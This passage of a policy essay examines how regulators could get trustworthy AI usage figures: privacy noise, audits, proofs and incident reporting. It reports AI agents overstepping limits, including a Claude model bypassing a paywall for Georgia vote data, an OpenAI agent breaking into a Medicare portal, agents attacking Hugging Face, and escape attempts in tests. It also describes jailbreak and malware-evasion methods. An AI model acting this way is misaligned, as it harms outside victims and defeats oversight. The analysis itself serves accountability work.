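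They also gave practical reasons, saying that constant Bluetooth use would drain batteries and that people might not use an app that recorded their location. The evidence on trust was mixed. In a poll by the Washington Post and the University of Maryland, more Americans trusted public health agencies to keep their information secure than trusted Apple and Google. But in a University of Washington survey, more than half of respondents were comfortable with the companies' map apps using location data to help stop the virus.

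The defenders soon had some evidence from Britain and Australia. While the British government was assuring people that its central app would protect their identities, leaked advice suggested that ministers could gain the ability to re-identify users. Hoepman reports that Australia's intelligence agencies "incidentally" collected data from the country's app.

The clearest test came in Singapore, where the authorities announced less than a year after TraceTogether's release that police could use its data in criminal investigations. (Chatham House lists Singapore among the countries that had switched to Apple and Google's system, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Buzzell had treated later misuse by governments as a remote worry, arguing that people should trust the strict limits in emergency health laws. Singapore's announcement makes that trust look misplaced. People did not carry the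 app to help police solve murders, even if some may think that is a good use of the records.

Apple and Google's design gives good protection against a police force acting alone, but much less against a state that can put pressure on the companies. Hoepman considers a case in which investigators want to know who was near a murder victim. They could publish the exposure keys from the victim's phone as if the victim had tested positive. Phones that had been nearby would find the match, but an ordinary app would warn only their owners. To get names, the police would need an app that reported matches to them, and Apple and Google would have to approve it. Hoepman notes that the companies have yielded to pressure before, for example when Apple moved cloud storage to servers in China. Even so, he concedes that the Singapore and Australia cases could be read as support for Apple and Google's approach.

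One can think that Apple and Google made the right decision and also that it should not have been theirs to make. Likewise in AI, the TraceTogether case supports giving a regulator totals instead of a database of conversations, but it does not justify letting the developer choose which totals to report.

### Who chooses the numbers in AI

Developers currently make most of the decisions about what to measure, whose use to sample, how to categorize it and who receives the results. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, observes that their published reports concentrate on work and the future of the economy, and leave companies in control of the story. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly said of safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

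Categories can hide information even when the numbers are accurate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compares donated conversations with OpenAI's statistics by sorting them into the same categories. One category, "Practical Guidance", includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice, so a health regulator who knew its exact size would still not know how many people were asking about their health. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports do not mention erotic content, although journalists and researchers have documented plenty of it. The companies may have counted it under a broader heading such as content creation. They may also have preferred not to draw attention to it; Nicholas notes that companies may hesitate to share data showing unsavory uses of their products.

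Outsiders have little to check these reports against. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public project that combines seven sets of conversations collected with users' consent. It has 24,521 in total, about a tenth as many as Anthropic analyzed for each outside team in its 2026 pilot.

The pilot shows how far a company can voluntarily limit its own control. The contracts with the three outside teams limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. According to Anthropic, it had no other say in the content, and the teams could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. It told the teams whenever it removed or edited a cluster and gave a brief reason. It also asked for some corrections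 to how their write-ups described the workings of its tool.

These terms are generous, but Anthropic's staff had the final say over which data to share. Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, left business customers out of the sample and paid for the analysis. A regulator might accept the privacy rule as it stands but would struggle with the rule on confidential information, since much of what it needs to know is confidential. Anthropic could also decline to run the program again. Marsh calls this situation "independence by permission", a phrase borrowed from research on social media.

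Marsh's experience shows what happens when companies cooperate less. During German state elections in 2024, Marsh and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people used certain election terms in chatbot prompts. They modeled the request on a European law that gives researchers access to platform data, but the relevant part was not yet fully in force. Microsoft supplied counts for a few keywords, mostly by month. The counts rose from 2,000–4,000 prompts per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. The researchers could not see what people had asked or refine their request after seeing the first results.

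### A company that is also the subject

The comparison with 2020 understates the problem in one respect. Apple and Google had commercial reasons for what they did. Buzzell suggests that strong privacy helped them keep customers' trust and avoid regulation. But the missing data concerned a virus, and neither company would have looked worse if it had shown that infections were rising.

An AI regulator wants data about the developer's own product, so the European Union's 2020 antitrust investigation of Apple's App Store would be a closer comparison than exposure notification. Few people would have let Apple decide which App Store figures the investigators could see.

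Apple and Google's main defense, that they were keeping data from governments that might abuse it, is also weaker for AI developers. A developer can make the same argument about conversations, and the Singapore case is a good reason to take it seriously. The argument is much harder to make about a count of how often the developer's safety filters fail, because withholding that count mostly protects the developer.

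### What a legislated list of metrics would change

A law could take the choices away from developers without giving a regulator any conversations:

| Choice | Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Under a legislated list |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Outside teams, subject to Anthropic's legal and privacy review | The law, or a regulator acting under it |
| Whose use to sample | Consumer accounts only | Every product the law names |
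| Categories | Outside teams wrote the questions, and Claude grouped the open-ended answers | The regulator defines them, identically for every company |
| Who receives results | Three groups that Anthropic chose, then the public | The regulator by right, and anyone else the law names |

A legal requirement would most immediately make omissions visible. If the law required a row for sexual content or conversations about suicide, a developer would have to fill it in or explain why it could not. In a voluntary report, the developer can leave the row out, and readers may never think to ask about it.

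Drafting the list would be difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports* suggests including how often people use these systems for legal or financial advice, how often the answers are wrong, how often people attempt prohibited uses and how often they get past the filters. A developer can estimate how often people seek such advice from its logs. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to check a sample of answers for accuracy, and to estimate how often people evade the filters, the developer would have to find cases its own filters had missed. A law that simply demanded these numbers would get poor estimates.

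A fixed list would also go out of date. A legislature writing one in 2023 would probably have left out the number of agent runs. It would be better for the law to state the purposes and let the regulator revise the list every year, in public and after consulting the companies about what they can measure. Developers would still compute the figures themselves, so a list would not ensure that the figures are accurate.

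It would also give the state a power it could misuse. In a similar request about Germany's 2025 federal election, Marsh found that many more prompts mentioned the far-right Alternative für Deutschland than any other party. That is useful to someone studying chatbots and elections, but a government might want the same count for each town to see where its opponents were gaining support. Such a request would be improper even though no individual could be identified. A law that lists what regulators may request should therefore also prohibit some requests, such as those for political opinions by small area, and should bar the police from using the reporting system to request individual conversations.

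## Can totals reveal rare and dangerous events?

Exposure notification dealt with events that were common and mattered about equally. Washington's estimate gave every infection in the same wave the same value, so losing a few infections in ENPA's noise hardly changed the result. With AI misuse, the event a regulator most needs to hear about may be a single case, such as one person using a chatbot to break into a government ministry while a million others ask it for recipes.

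Two disclosures from October 2026 show the contrast between an aggregate figure and a report of a single incident. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which about 0.002 percent broke the company's election rules. That is five conversations if the rate applies to the whole sample, but fewer if the sample included other countries and the rate, like those reported alongside it, is a share of US conversations. Later that month, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that a Claude model working on an internal statistics project had, without being asked, got past a paywall to collect vote counts that Georgia sells. The model changed no records and never reached the voter registration system, but Anthropic notified the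 state and the White House.

The Georgia incident could not have appeared in the election figures, because they describe conversations with users. The figures did serve their intended purpose. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting rose from about 0.5 percent of US conversations in the October analysis to more than 5 percent on Election Day. A tenfold rise is easy to see in a total, but a single event may not be visible at all.

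### The limit follows from the definition of privacy

Suppose a regulator receives a weekly table protected by differential privacy. One row counts requests for help making a nerve agent, and the regulator investigates whenever the published number is high enough. Let D be a week's data with no such request, and D′ the same data with one person's request added. Let S be the set of published results that set off the alarm. The probability of a false alarm, a, is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. Because the definition of differential privacy applies to the two datasets in either order,

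Pr[alarm when one person makes the request] ≤ e^ε × a + δ

With an epsilon of 1, a delta of zero and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the alarm will sound for a real request at most 2.7 percent of the time. A delta of 1 in 100,000 would add only a thousandth of a percentage point to that limit. A better statistical test can't get past the limit, because the inequality holds for every S, and so for every rule the regulator might apply to the published number.

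The regulator could accept more false alarms or weaker privacy. Detecting a single request nine times out of ten, with false alarms still at 1 percent, would require an epsilon of at least ln 90, or about 4.5. But then someone trying to find out whether Bob had asked about an illness could succeed just as often. The same inequality limits guesses about Bob's answer in a survey, and it protects someone planning a poisoning as much as it protects a patient.

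### How many people it takes to set off the alarm

The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. If each person can change the count by at most one, the probability that the noise exceeds a positive number t is ½e^(−εt). When ε is 1, this probability is 1 percent at t = ln 50, or about 3.9, so the regulator sets the alarm threshold at that value.

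If one person makes the request, the count reaches the threshold only if the noise adds at least 2.9. This happens 2.7 percent of the time, which is the most the inequality allows. If five people make it, the true count is already above the threshold and the alarm fails only when the noise is below −1.1, so the regulator catches them about 83 percent of the time.

ENPA's noise of about 6 among 100,000 phones would hide far more, although Apple and Google calculated a similar formal guarantee for its totals. The regulator would have to set the alarm at about 14 to keep false alarms near 1 percent:

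| People responsible | Chance of an alarm, noise added once (ε = 1) | Chance of an alarm, ENPA's method with 100,000 phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | about 2% |
| 3 | 20% | about 3% |
| 5 | 83% | about 7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | about 24% |
| 20 | almost 100% | about 85% |

ENPA's noise also grows with the number of phones, reaching about 18 for a million, while noise added once stays the same.

The five people in this example must all be different, because the software caps how much each person can add to the count. Someone who asks about nerve agents fifty times is therefore no easier to detect than someone who asks once. This is a problem for a regulator, since persistence is one of the better signs that a person is serious.

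### Small groups disappear as well

Systems that rely on minimum group sizes have a similar blind spot. Tamkin and colleagues designed Anthropic Insights partly to find "unknown unknowns", meaning uses and risks that nobody had predicted. But the system drops small clusters and removes descriptions that could identify a small organization, such as a business of 15 people. The rule about descriptions would presumably also hide a criminal gang of that size.

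The 10-user minimum in Google's analysis of Gemini conversations would have excluded the five conversations that broke Anthropic's election rules, even if they had been nearly identical. Anthropic could still publish a rate for them, presumably because it sorted conversations into categories it had defined in advance. Predefined categories can therefore count rare events that somebody expected, but the open-ended clusters meant to reveal unexpected events tend to omit the rare ones.

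Sampling makes rare events even harder to detect. If people held 100 million conversations in a week and the developer analyzed 250,000 of them, a single dangerous conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample. A developer can avoid this by analyzing every conversation, since the software is cheap to run.

Neither noise nor a minimum group size would hide a large campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A regulator could see a campaign of that size in almost any table with a suitable row.

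### Counting alarms and bans

A regulator could ask developers how often their safety filters raised an alarm and how many accounts they closed, rather than search for dangerous events among ordinary conversations. These counts exclude most harmless use, so dangerous events make up a larger share of what is counted.

Filters make mistakes, though, and when real events are rare, the mistakes can outnumber them. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic's filter against distillation has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. But an election filter that wrongly flagged even 0.1 percent of conversations would produce about 250 false alarms in Anthropic's October sample, alongside five real violations. If the violations doubled to ten, the total would rise from 255 to 260, and no official would notice.

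Counting only confirmed cases solves much of this but requires human review. It also leaves open what counts as one case. The 24,000 accounts belonged to three campaigns, but a table of bans would give them 24,000 times the weight of one account used to plan a biological attack.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) provides something close to the table a regulator might want. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Staff compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5 percent had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent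 in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

The trend is useful, and nobody could have established it from one case, but the number of techniques used did not single out the most dangerous operation. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude Code attacked targets around the world with little human help. The operation used 30 techniques, about as many as plenty of medium-risk attackers. The least skilled attackers averaged 16 and the most skilled 20, so you can infer little about any attacker from the count. The operation was dangerous because the attackers had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another by itself, which the catalog of techniques did not cover.

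Anthropic scored the campaign 100 out of 100 for risk. A regulator could ask for the number of cases above a certain score, and even one case in the highest range would at least prompt it to follow up. This would improve on counting bans, but it depends on staff examining each account closely enough to score it, and Anthropic was able to include only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail. The regulator would also want an immediate event report for any case in the highest range, so the count would mainly help show that no report was missing.

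### Removing the protection from banned accounts

The inequality applies only to people whom the guarantee covers. A regulator could define the guarantee to cover every user except those the developer has banned for serious misuse. The developer would then add noise to ordinary users' data but report the number of bans exactly, so a single nerve-agent case would always be reported as 1.

Because banned accounts are counted exactly, a company's decision to ban someone also takes away their privacy protection. Few people think a would-be poisoner has a right to that protection. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases in which Anthropic banned researchers who had used Claude for advanced biology with both peaceful and military applications. Some people banned on such grounds may turn out to have been doing legitimate work.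 An appeal process and a delay before a banned account enters the exact count would help.

The account may also belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminal hackers who stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anyone looking only at the account would have seen the company that paid for it, so removing the account's privacy protection would have exposed the victim of the theft.

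The privacy guarantee also requires each ban to depend only on the banned account's own behavior. But developers sometimes ban accounts for resembling one another, as Anthropic did with the coordinated requests for search-engine keywords. If an innocent user's conversations can affect whether the software recognizes such a group, they can change the exact number of bans, and the guarantee no longer holds for that user.

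Even an exact count of bans includes only people the developer has already caught, so a regulator can use it to learn about known cases but not to find unknown ones.

### Letting a total trigger a request for records

Another proposal uses totals to trigger closer inspection. The regulator would normally see only noisy counts, but if a count exceeded a set threshold, the regulator could demand the records behind it for the dates it covered. Officials would never see most users' conversations.

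An authority could not have done this with ENPA, because the records were on the phones and nobody could tell which phone had contributed what. It would be possible with AI developers that keep conversations on their own servers, if they still have them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, note that a company running a model may choose not to store what users type, to protect their privacy. They also point out that enforcers will need a way to identify people who do harm with AI agents. Without a rule on keeping records, a tripwire would sometimes go off when there were no records to examine.

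False alarms are more serious when each one gives the state access to people's conversations. If the weekly table has 200 rows and each has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the regulator would demand records without cause about twice a week. To reduce this to about once a year, it would have to raise the threshold from 3.9 to 8.6. Five people making dangerous requests would then set off the alarm only 1.4 percent of the time, while ten would set it off 88 percent of the time. A tripwire therefore suits coordinated campaigns and sudden surges but is close to useless for lone offenders, and it becomes less effective as the regulator watches more rows.

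Aggregate reporting may also be slow. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A quarterly total could help officials work out what had happened, but it would arrive too late to help them stop the attack. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, which is a much faster channel.

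A developer could avoid the noise by checking the exact count itself and alerting the regulator at the first confirmed case. That seems sensible for the worst categories, but the alert would be an event report, and the total would only trigger it.

### Exact counts for the developer's own incidents

The inequality doesn't apply to a company's own tests and internal work, because they contain no user conversations that need to be protected with noise. The Georgia incident could have been reported as an exact count of 1.

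Even without noise, a large total can hide a serious event among less serious ones. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some came from tests designed to make models misbehave. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. But they also included the attack on Hugging Face, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the most severe his company had seen.

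Such numbers are large because the companies run so many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of experiments, where the task was impossible to complete without escaping. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A regulator could use an exact count to tell whether the rate was falling from one model to the next, but no reader would notice one extra attempt in that total, even if it had reached a hospital's computer systems.

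It would help if developers' counts separated tests from real work, attempts from successes, and incidents that stayed inside the company from those that affected anyone outside it. The last group should be small enough for each case to get its own report. The difficulty would then be deciding how serious an incident is before anyone has fully investigated it, which has already caused trouble for the reporting thresholds in state law.

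### What investigators learned from individual accounts

Threat reports, in which companies describe how criminals and governments have misused their products, show some of what totals leave out. The longest case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is about a group that the company links to Russian espionage. In a table of totals, the group might have raised the counts for phishing, malware and stolen passwords by one or two. Investigators examined the group's activity and found that it had attacked or planned to attack more than 20 organizations, many of them in the Ukrainian government or the drone industry.

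They also found out how the group worked. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. To reach people indirectly, the group broke into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected the guests' traffic to its own servers. A security agency can use those details to decide whom to warn, and other developers can use them to decide what to look for. No feasible set of rows would have contained these details, because someone would have had to anticipate the hotel Wi-Fi attack to define a row for it.

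Like other event reports, threat reports lack a denominator. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse. An earlier report, from August 2025, suggests that its cases probably reflect patterns across all frontier models, but Anthropic selected those cases for their sophistication and found them on its own service. A regulator would need comparable counts from several developers to test that claim.

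The two kinds of evidence can inform each other. Once investigators have described an agent that keeps rewriting malware until nothing detects it, developers can look for the same behavior elsewhere and count it. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add behavior like that seen in the 2025 espionage campaign to the catalog. If MITRE adds it, the next year's table could have a row for it.

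## Can a regulator trust figures from the company it regulates?

A new row in a table is only useful if the developer fills it in honestly. Health authorities rarely had to worry about this with ENPA, because the reports came from a huge number of phones whose owners gained nothing by falsifying them. To inflate Washington's count of warnings, someone would have had to alter software that Apple or Google controlled and get past the attestation check. Even then, each false report could have added only one to a bin. A hundred false reports would have changed the Omicron wave's total of 899,000 warnings by about 0.01 percent.

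Health authorities had to trust Apple and Google's code, and a bug in it could have affected millions of phones at once. But neither company stood to lose anything if the totals were high.

An AI developer builds the model, the software that logs its conversations and the classifier that sorts them. An engineer can change the developer's entire total by editing one setting. High numbers could drive away customers or bring new regulation, so even an honest employee choosing between two reasonable definitions of misuse has a reason to prefer the one that produces the lower count.

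Suppose that in one quarter, a model helps 1,000 people break into computer networks. The developer's classifier scores every conversation from 0 to 100, and the developer counts those that score 95 or more. Forty do, so the report consists of 40 ones and many millions of zeros. The report passes ENPA's range proof, which checks only that every entry is 0 or 1, and the regulator receives a total that is too low by a factor of 25. The developer could also lower the total by leaving out its business customers or by not logging one of its products. The report would still pass, because the proof covers only the entries that are submitted.

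### Proving which program produced the number

A regulator could specify the classifier and the cutoff, and require the developer to run them in a trusted execution environment, as Google does for Recorder. Attestation would then prove that the agreed program computed the total from the data it received, so the developer could not secretly raise the cutoff from 80 to 95 in a quarter with a high total. But attestation can't show that the program received every conversation or that the classifier is accurate. The regulator would also have to trust the maker of the chip.

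A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't require trusting a chip. Every evening, the developer would compute a fingerprint of its logs and send it to the regulator. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the conversations, but it would no longer match the logs if anyone later changed a single character. At the end of the quarter, the developer would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the agreed program gives the reported total when run on logs with those fingerprints.

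Proving what a language model computed takes far more computation than running the model, so a regulator might have to accept a simpler classifier, or proofs for only a random sample of conversations. The method also can't detect a conversation that the developer left out before computing the fingerprint.

Both methods therefore prove that the arithmetic is right but not that the records are complete. The best check on completeness is a record that the company wants to be complete. Developers meter requests to charge for them, so the number of paid requests in a regulator's report should match the invoices. A company that hid a tenth of its paid traffic would have revenue it couldn't explain. Free conversations and internal tests produce no invoices, so for those a regulator could compare the reported number of runs with the computing time the company used, which is a much rougher check.

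### Sending the test to the data

MedPerf, a project of the engineering consortium MLCommons, tests medical AI models on patient data without collecting the data. Medical AI often performs worse at hospitals that didn't supply its training data, but hospitals can't easily share patients' scans. In MedPerf, a committee defines a task and how to score it. Developers package their models in a standard format, and each hospital runs them on its own scans and computers. Hospital staff look at the scores and decide whether to release them.

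The organizers of a brain-tumor challenge used MedPerf to test models at 32 institutions. The models did well on average but failed badly on some kinds of data, and a single overall score would have hidden those failures.

People can trust these scores mainly because the hospital has no stake in how well an outside developer's model does, and the developer never handles the scans. A hospital can still mislabel a scan, and the platform can't verify that the patients are typical.

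This separation is missing when a developer counts real use of its chatbot, since the developer usually owns the model and stores the conversations. Business customers could restore some of it. For example, a bank that uses a model in its own cloud account could run the regulator's program on its logs and return only counts. The regulator could then compare those counts with the developer's figures for similar customers. The bank would also have reasons to look good, but they would differ from the developer's.

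The separation is easier to achieve when a regulator wants to test a model than when it wants to count what users do with it. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI, an AI auditing institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. Google's researchers write that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so it can't train a model to pass them. A sealed test like this gives good evidence of how a model answers those prompts, provided the model doesn't recognize it as a test, but it doesn't measure how many customers ask similar things.

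### Auditors who read a sample

The most direct way to check a total is to have an outsider read some of the underlying records. Suppose a developer reports that 0.1 percent of conversations broke a rule. An auditor who reads 10,000 conversations chosen at random should find about 10 violations if that figure is accurate, and about 30 if the true rate is 0.3 percent. If the auditor objects at 20 or more, the chance of objecting to an accurate figure is less than 1 percent, and the chance of catching the false one is about 98 percent. At a minute per conversation, the reading would take one person about a month.

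Checking the rate of a rarer event takes a larger sample. Anthropic reported that 0.002 percent of conversations broke its election rules. An auditor would have to read 500,000 conversations to tell, with the same reliability, whether the true rate was three times as high. That is twice as many as Anthropic had its software analyze. The auditor could save a lot of time by reading mostly conversations that the classifier had come close to flagging, but would then rely on the classifier to rank them sensibly.

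Sampling also reduces privacy, since a person reads conversations that users thought were private. And it can't reveal records the company never gave the auditor.

An auditor could test for missing records by sending the model 200 rule-breaking requests from ordinary accounts, then checking how many the developer counted. If it counted 150, the classifier catches roughly three-quarters of such requests, and the true number behind a reported total of 3,000 is probably closer to 4,000. Researchers helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions in a similar way, by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory. But real criminals may disguise their requests better than auditors do, in which case even 4,000 would be too low.

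Auditors would have to repeat these checks often. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The error rate an auditor measures for a classifier in March may no longer hold after the developer releases a new model in May.

### Reviewers who see more than the public

There is some evidence that outsiders who see more than a company publishes can sometimes get it to correct its account. Anthropic writes reports assessing whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and it has let METR review fuller versions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials, and METR discussed the redactions in its published review. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly but that more analysis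 would improve it in some places. METR published original and updated versions of a later review (2026), which covered the risk that AI could automate research, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines of the update.

A report can be accurate in every line and still give too favorable an impression if the company chose the examples. Neither sealed hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof would reveal that selection. A regulator that receives only totals has a similar problem, which is a good reason to let somebody read the cases behind the totals.

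Companies sometimes publish embarrassing information about themselves. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 report that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. A quarterly count of monitoring alarms would have included nothing from those agents, whatever they did. A regulator that asks for the number of alarms should therefore also ask what share of agent runs the company monitored.

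METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A regulator could require the same statement from every auditor so that readers know whether omissions matter. The statement would mean little, though, if the company had also decided what the auditor could see.

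### What the White House auditors may see

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the accord that the White House published in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so the auditors could start work a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

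The published commitments do not appear to give auditors a right to see any particular records, such as logs or conversations. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the assessment requirements as broad and says that officials announced no way to enforce them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism seems right. A developer could keep its promise either by giving an auditor full access to its records or by hiring the firm that designed its controls.

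The accord also asks auditors to assess whether safety controls work, which is different from checking a reported number. An auditor might confirm that a company has a monitoring team, a written procedure and a working alarm without checking any of its figures. If the government wants to rely on usage figures, it should ask the auditors to recompute a few of them from raw records.

According to Mint Research, Illinois's new law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 1, 2028. AVERI, which endorsed the bill, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. This is only partly reassuring,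 because companies choose and pay their financial auditors. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the developer for the audit.

### The Medicare breach and the value of old logs

A duty to preserve logs lets people find out later that a figure was wrong, though it doesn't prove that a figure is right. A breach in Australia shows why the duty matters. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

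On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the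 breach nine days after the email. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay.

If Australia had required OpenAI to report every quarter how many outside systems its agents had broken into, the April to June figure, filed in July, might well have left out the Medicare portal. The people who signed it might have believed it was correct. A range proof would still have passed, and a penalty for lying would not have prevented an honest mistake. OpenAI could find the breach only because it still had records of its agents' actions in June.

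A reporting rule should therefore require developers to correct old figures when they discover new cases. Statistics offices routinely revise economic data this way. Readers should treat the latest quarter's AI figures as provisional.

Storing users' conversations exposes them to hackers and police, so long retention is much easier to justify for logs of a company's own tests. A nightly fingerprint of the logs would reveal later changes, but not entries that were false when the agent wrote them, as some were in the Hugging Face case.

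### Checking against victims and insiders

OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. The agency didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word, because it ran the portal and could check its own server for traces. A victim's records are especially useful to a regulator because the developer did not write them.

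The victim of an incident sometimes learns of it before the developer does. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. A regulator comparing OpenAI's incident count from that week with a report from Hugging Face would have seen immediately that the attack was missing from the count.

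In other cases the victim doesn't notice the attack. Services Australia apparently learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. Hollingworth reports that three other Australian government systems were potentially compromised. Victims may also not know whose agent attacked them, or that the attacker was an AI.

Employees can fill part of this gap. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published a story in which unnamed employees acknowledged having known about it for weeks. Before then, a count based on OpenAI's disclosures would have omitted an incident that employees knew about.

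A regulator with two independent lists of incidents can estimate how many are missing from both by counting how many appear on both. Suppose a developer reports 30 intrusions by its agents, victims report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer has reported 12 of the victims' 20 cases, or 60 percent. If it reported the same share of all intrusions, the true number is 30 divided by 0.6, or 50. The two lists contain 38 different cases, so about 12 are still unknown. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because a spectacular attack will probably appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

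### What a fine can do

The law can also punish false figures. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

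In purely financial terms, a fine deters a company from lying only if

(probability of detection) × (fine) > (gain from the lie)

If the state catches one false figure in twenty, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000. A company that thought it would lose one large customer by reporting honestly might save money by lying. Executives also worry about their reputations and about lawsuits, so the deterrent is stronger than this calculation suggests. Duball notes that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents.

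Fines don't prevent honest errors, and fining companies for high counts would discourage them from looking for incidents. The law should penalize concealing incidents and failing to correct known errors, but not accurately reporting a high count.

A regulator can also strengthen deterrence by making lies more likely to be detected. Raising the chance of detection from one in twenty to one in two would increase the expected fine for a lie as much as raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million. Auditors with a right to read the logs could probably achieve much of that increase in detection.

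## Whose use goes uncounted?

An auditor's right to read a developer's logs is of little use if the developer doesn't have them. In exposure notification, contact records stayed on people's phones, and ENPA counted only people who had agreed to take part. AI companies now offer some business customers similar protections. These protections exclude some people from the totals, and those people may use AI differently from everyone else.

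### The dispute over keeping data for 30 days

Many businesses buy AI under a zero-retention contract, which means the developer stores neither their prompts nor the answers. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these terms as standard for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open a stored conversation, for instance after software had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

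Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models on these terms, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called its data retention rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow.

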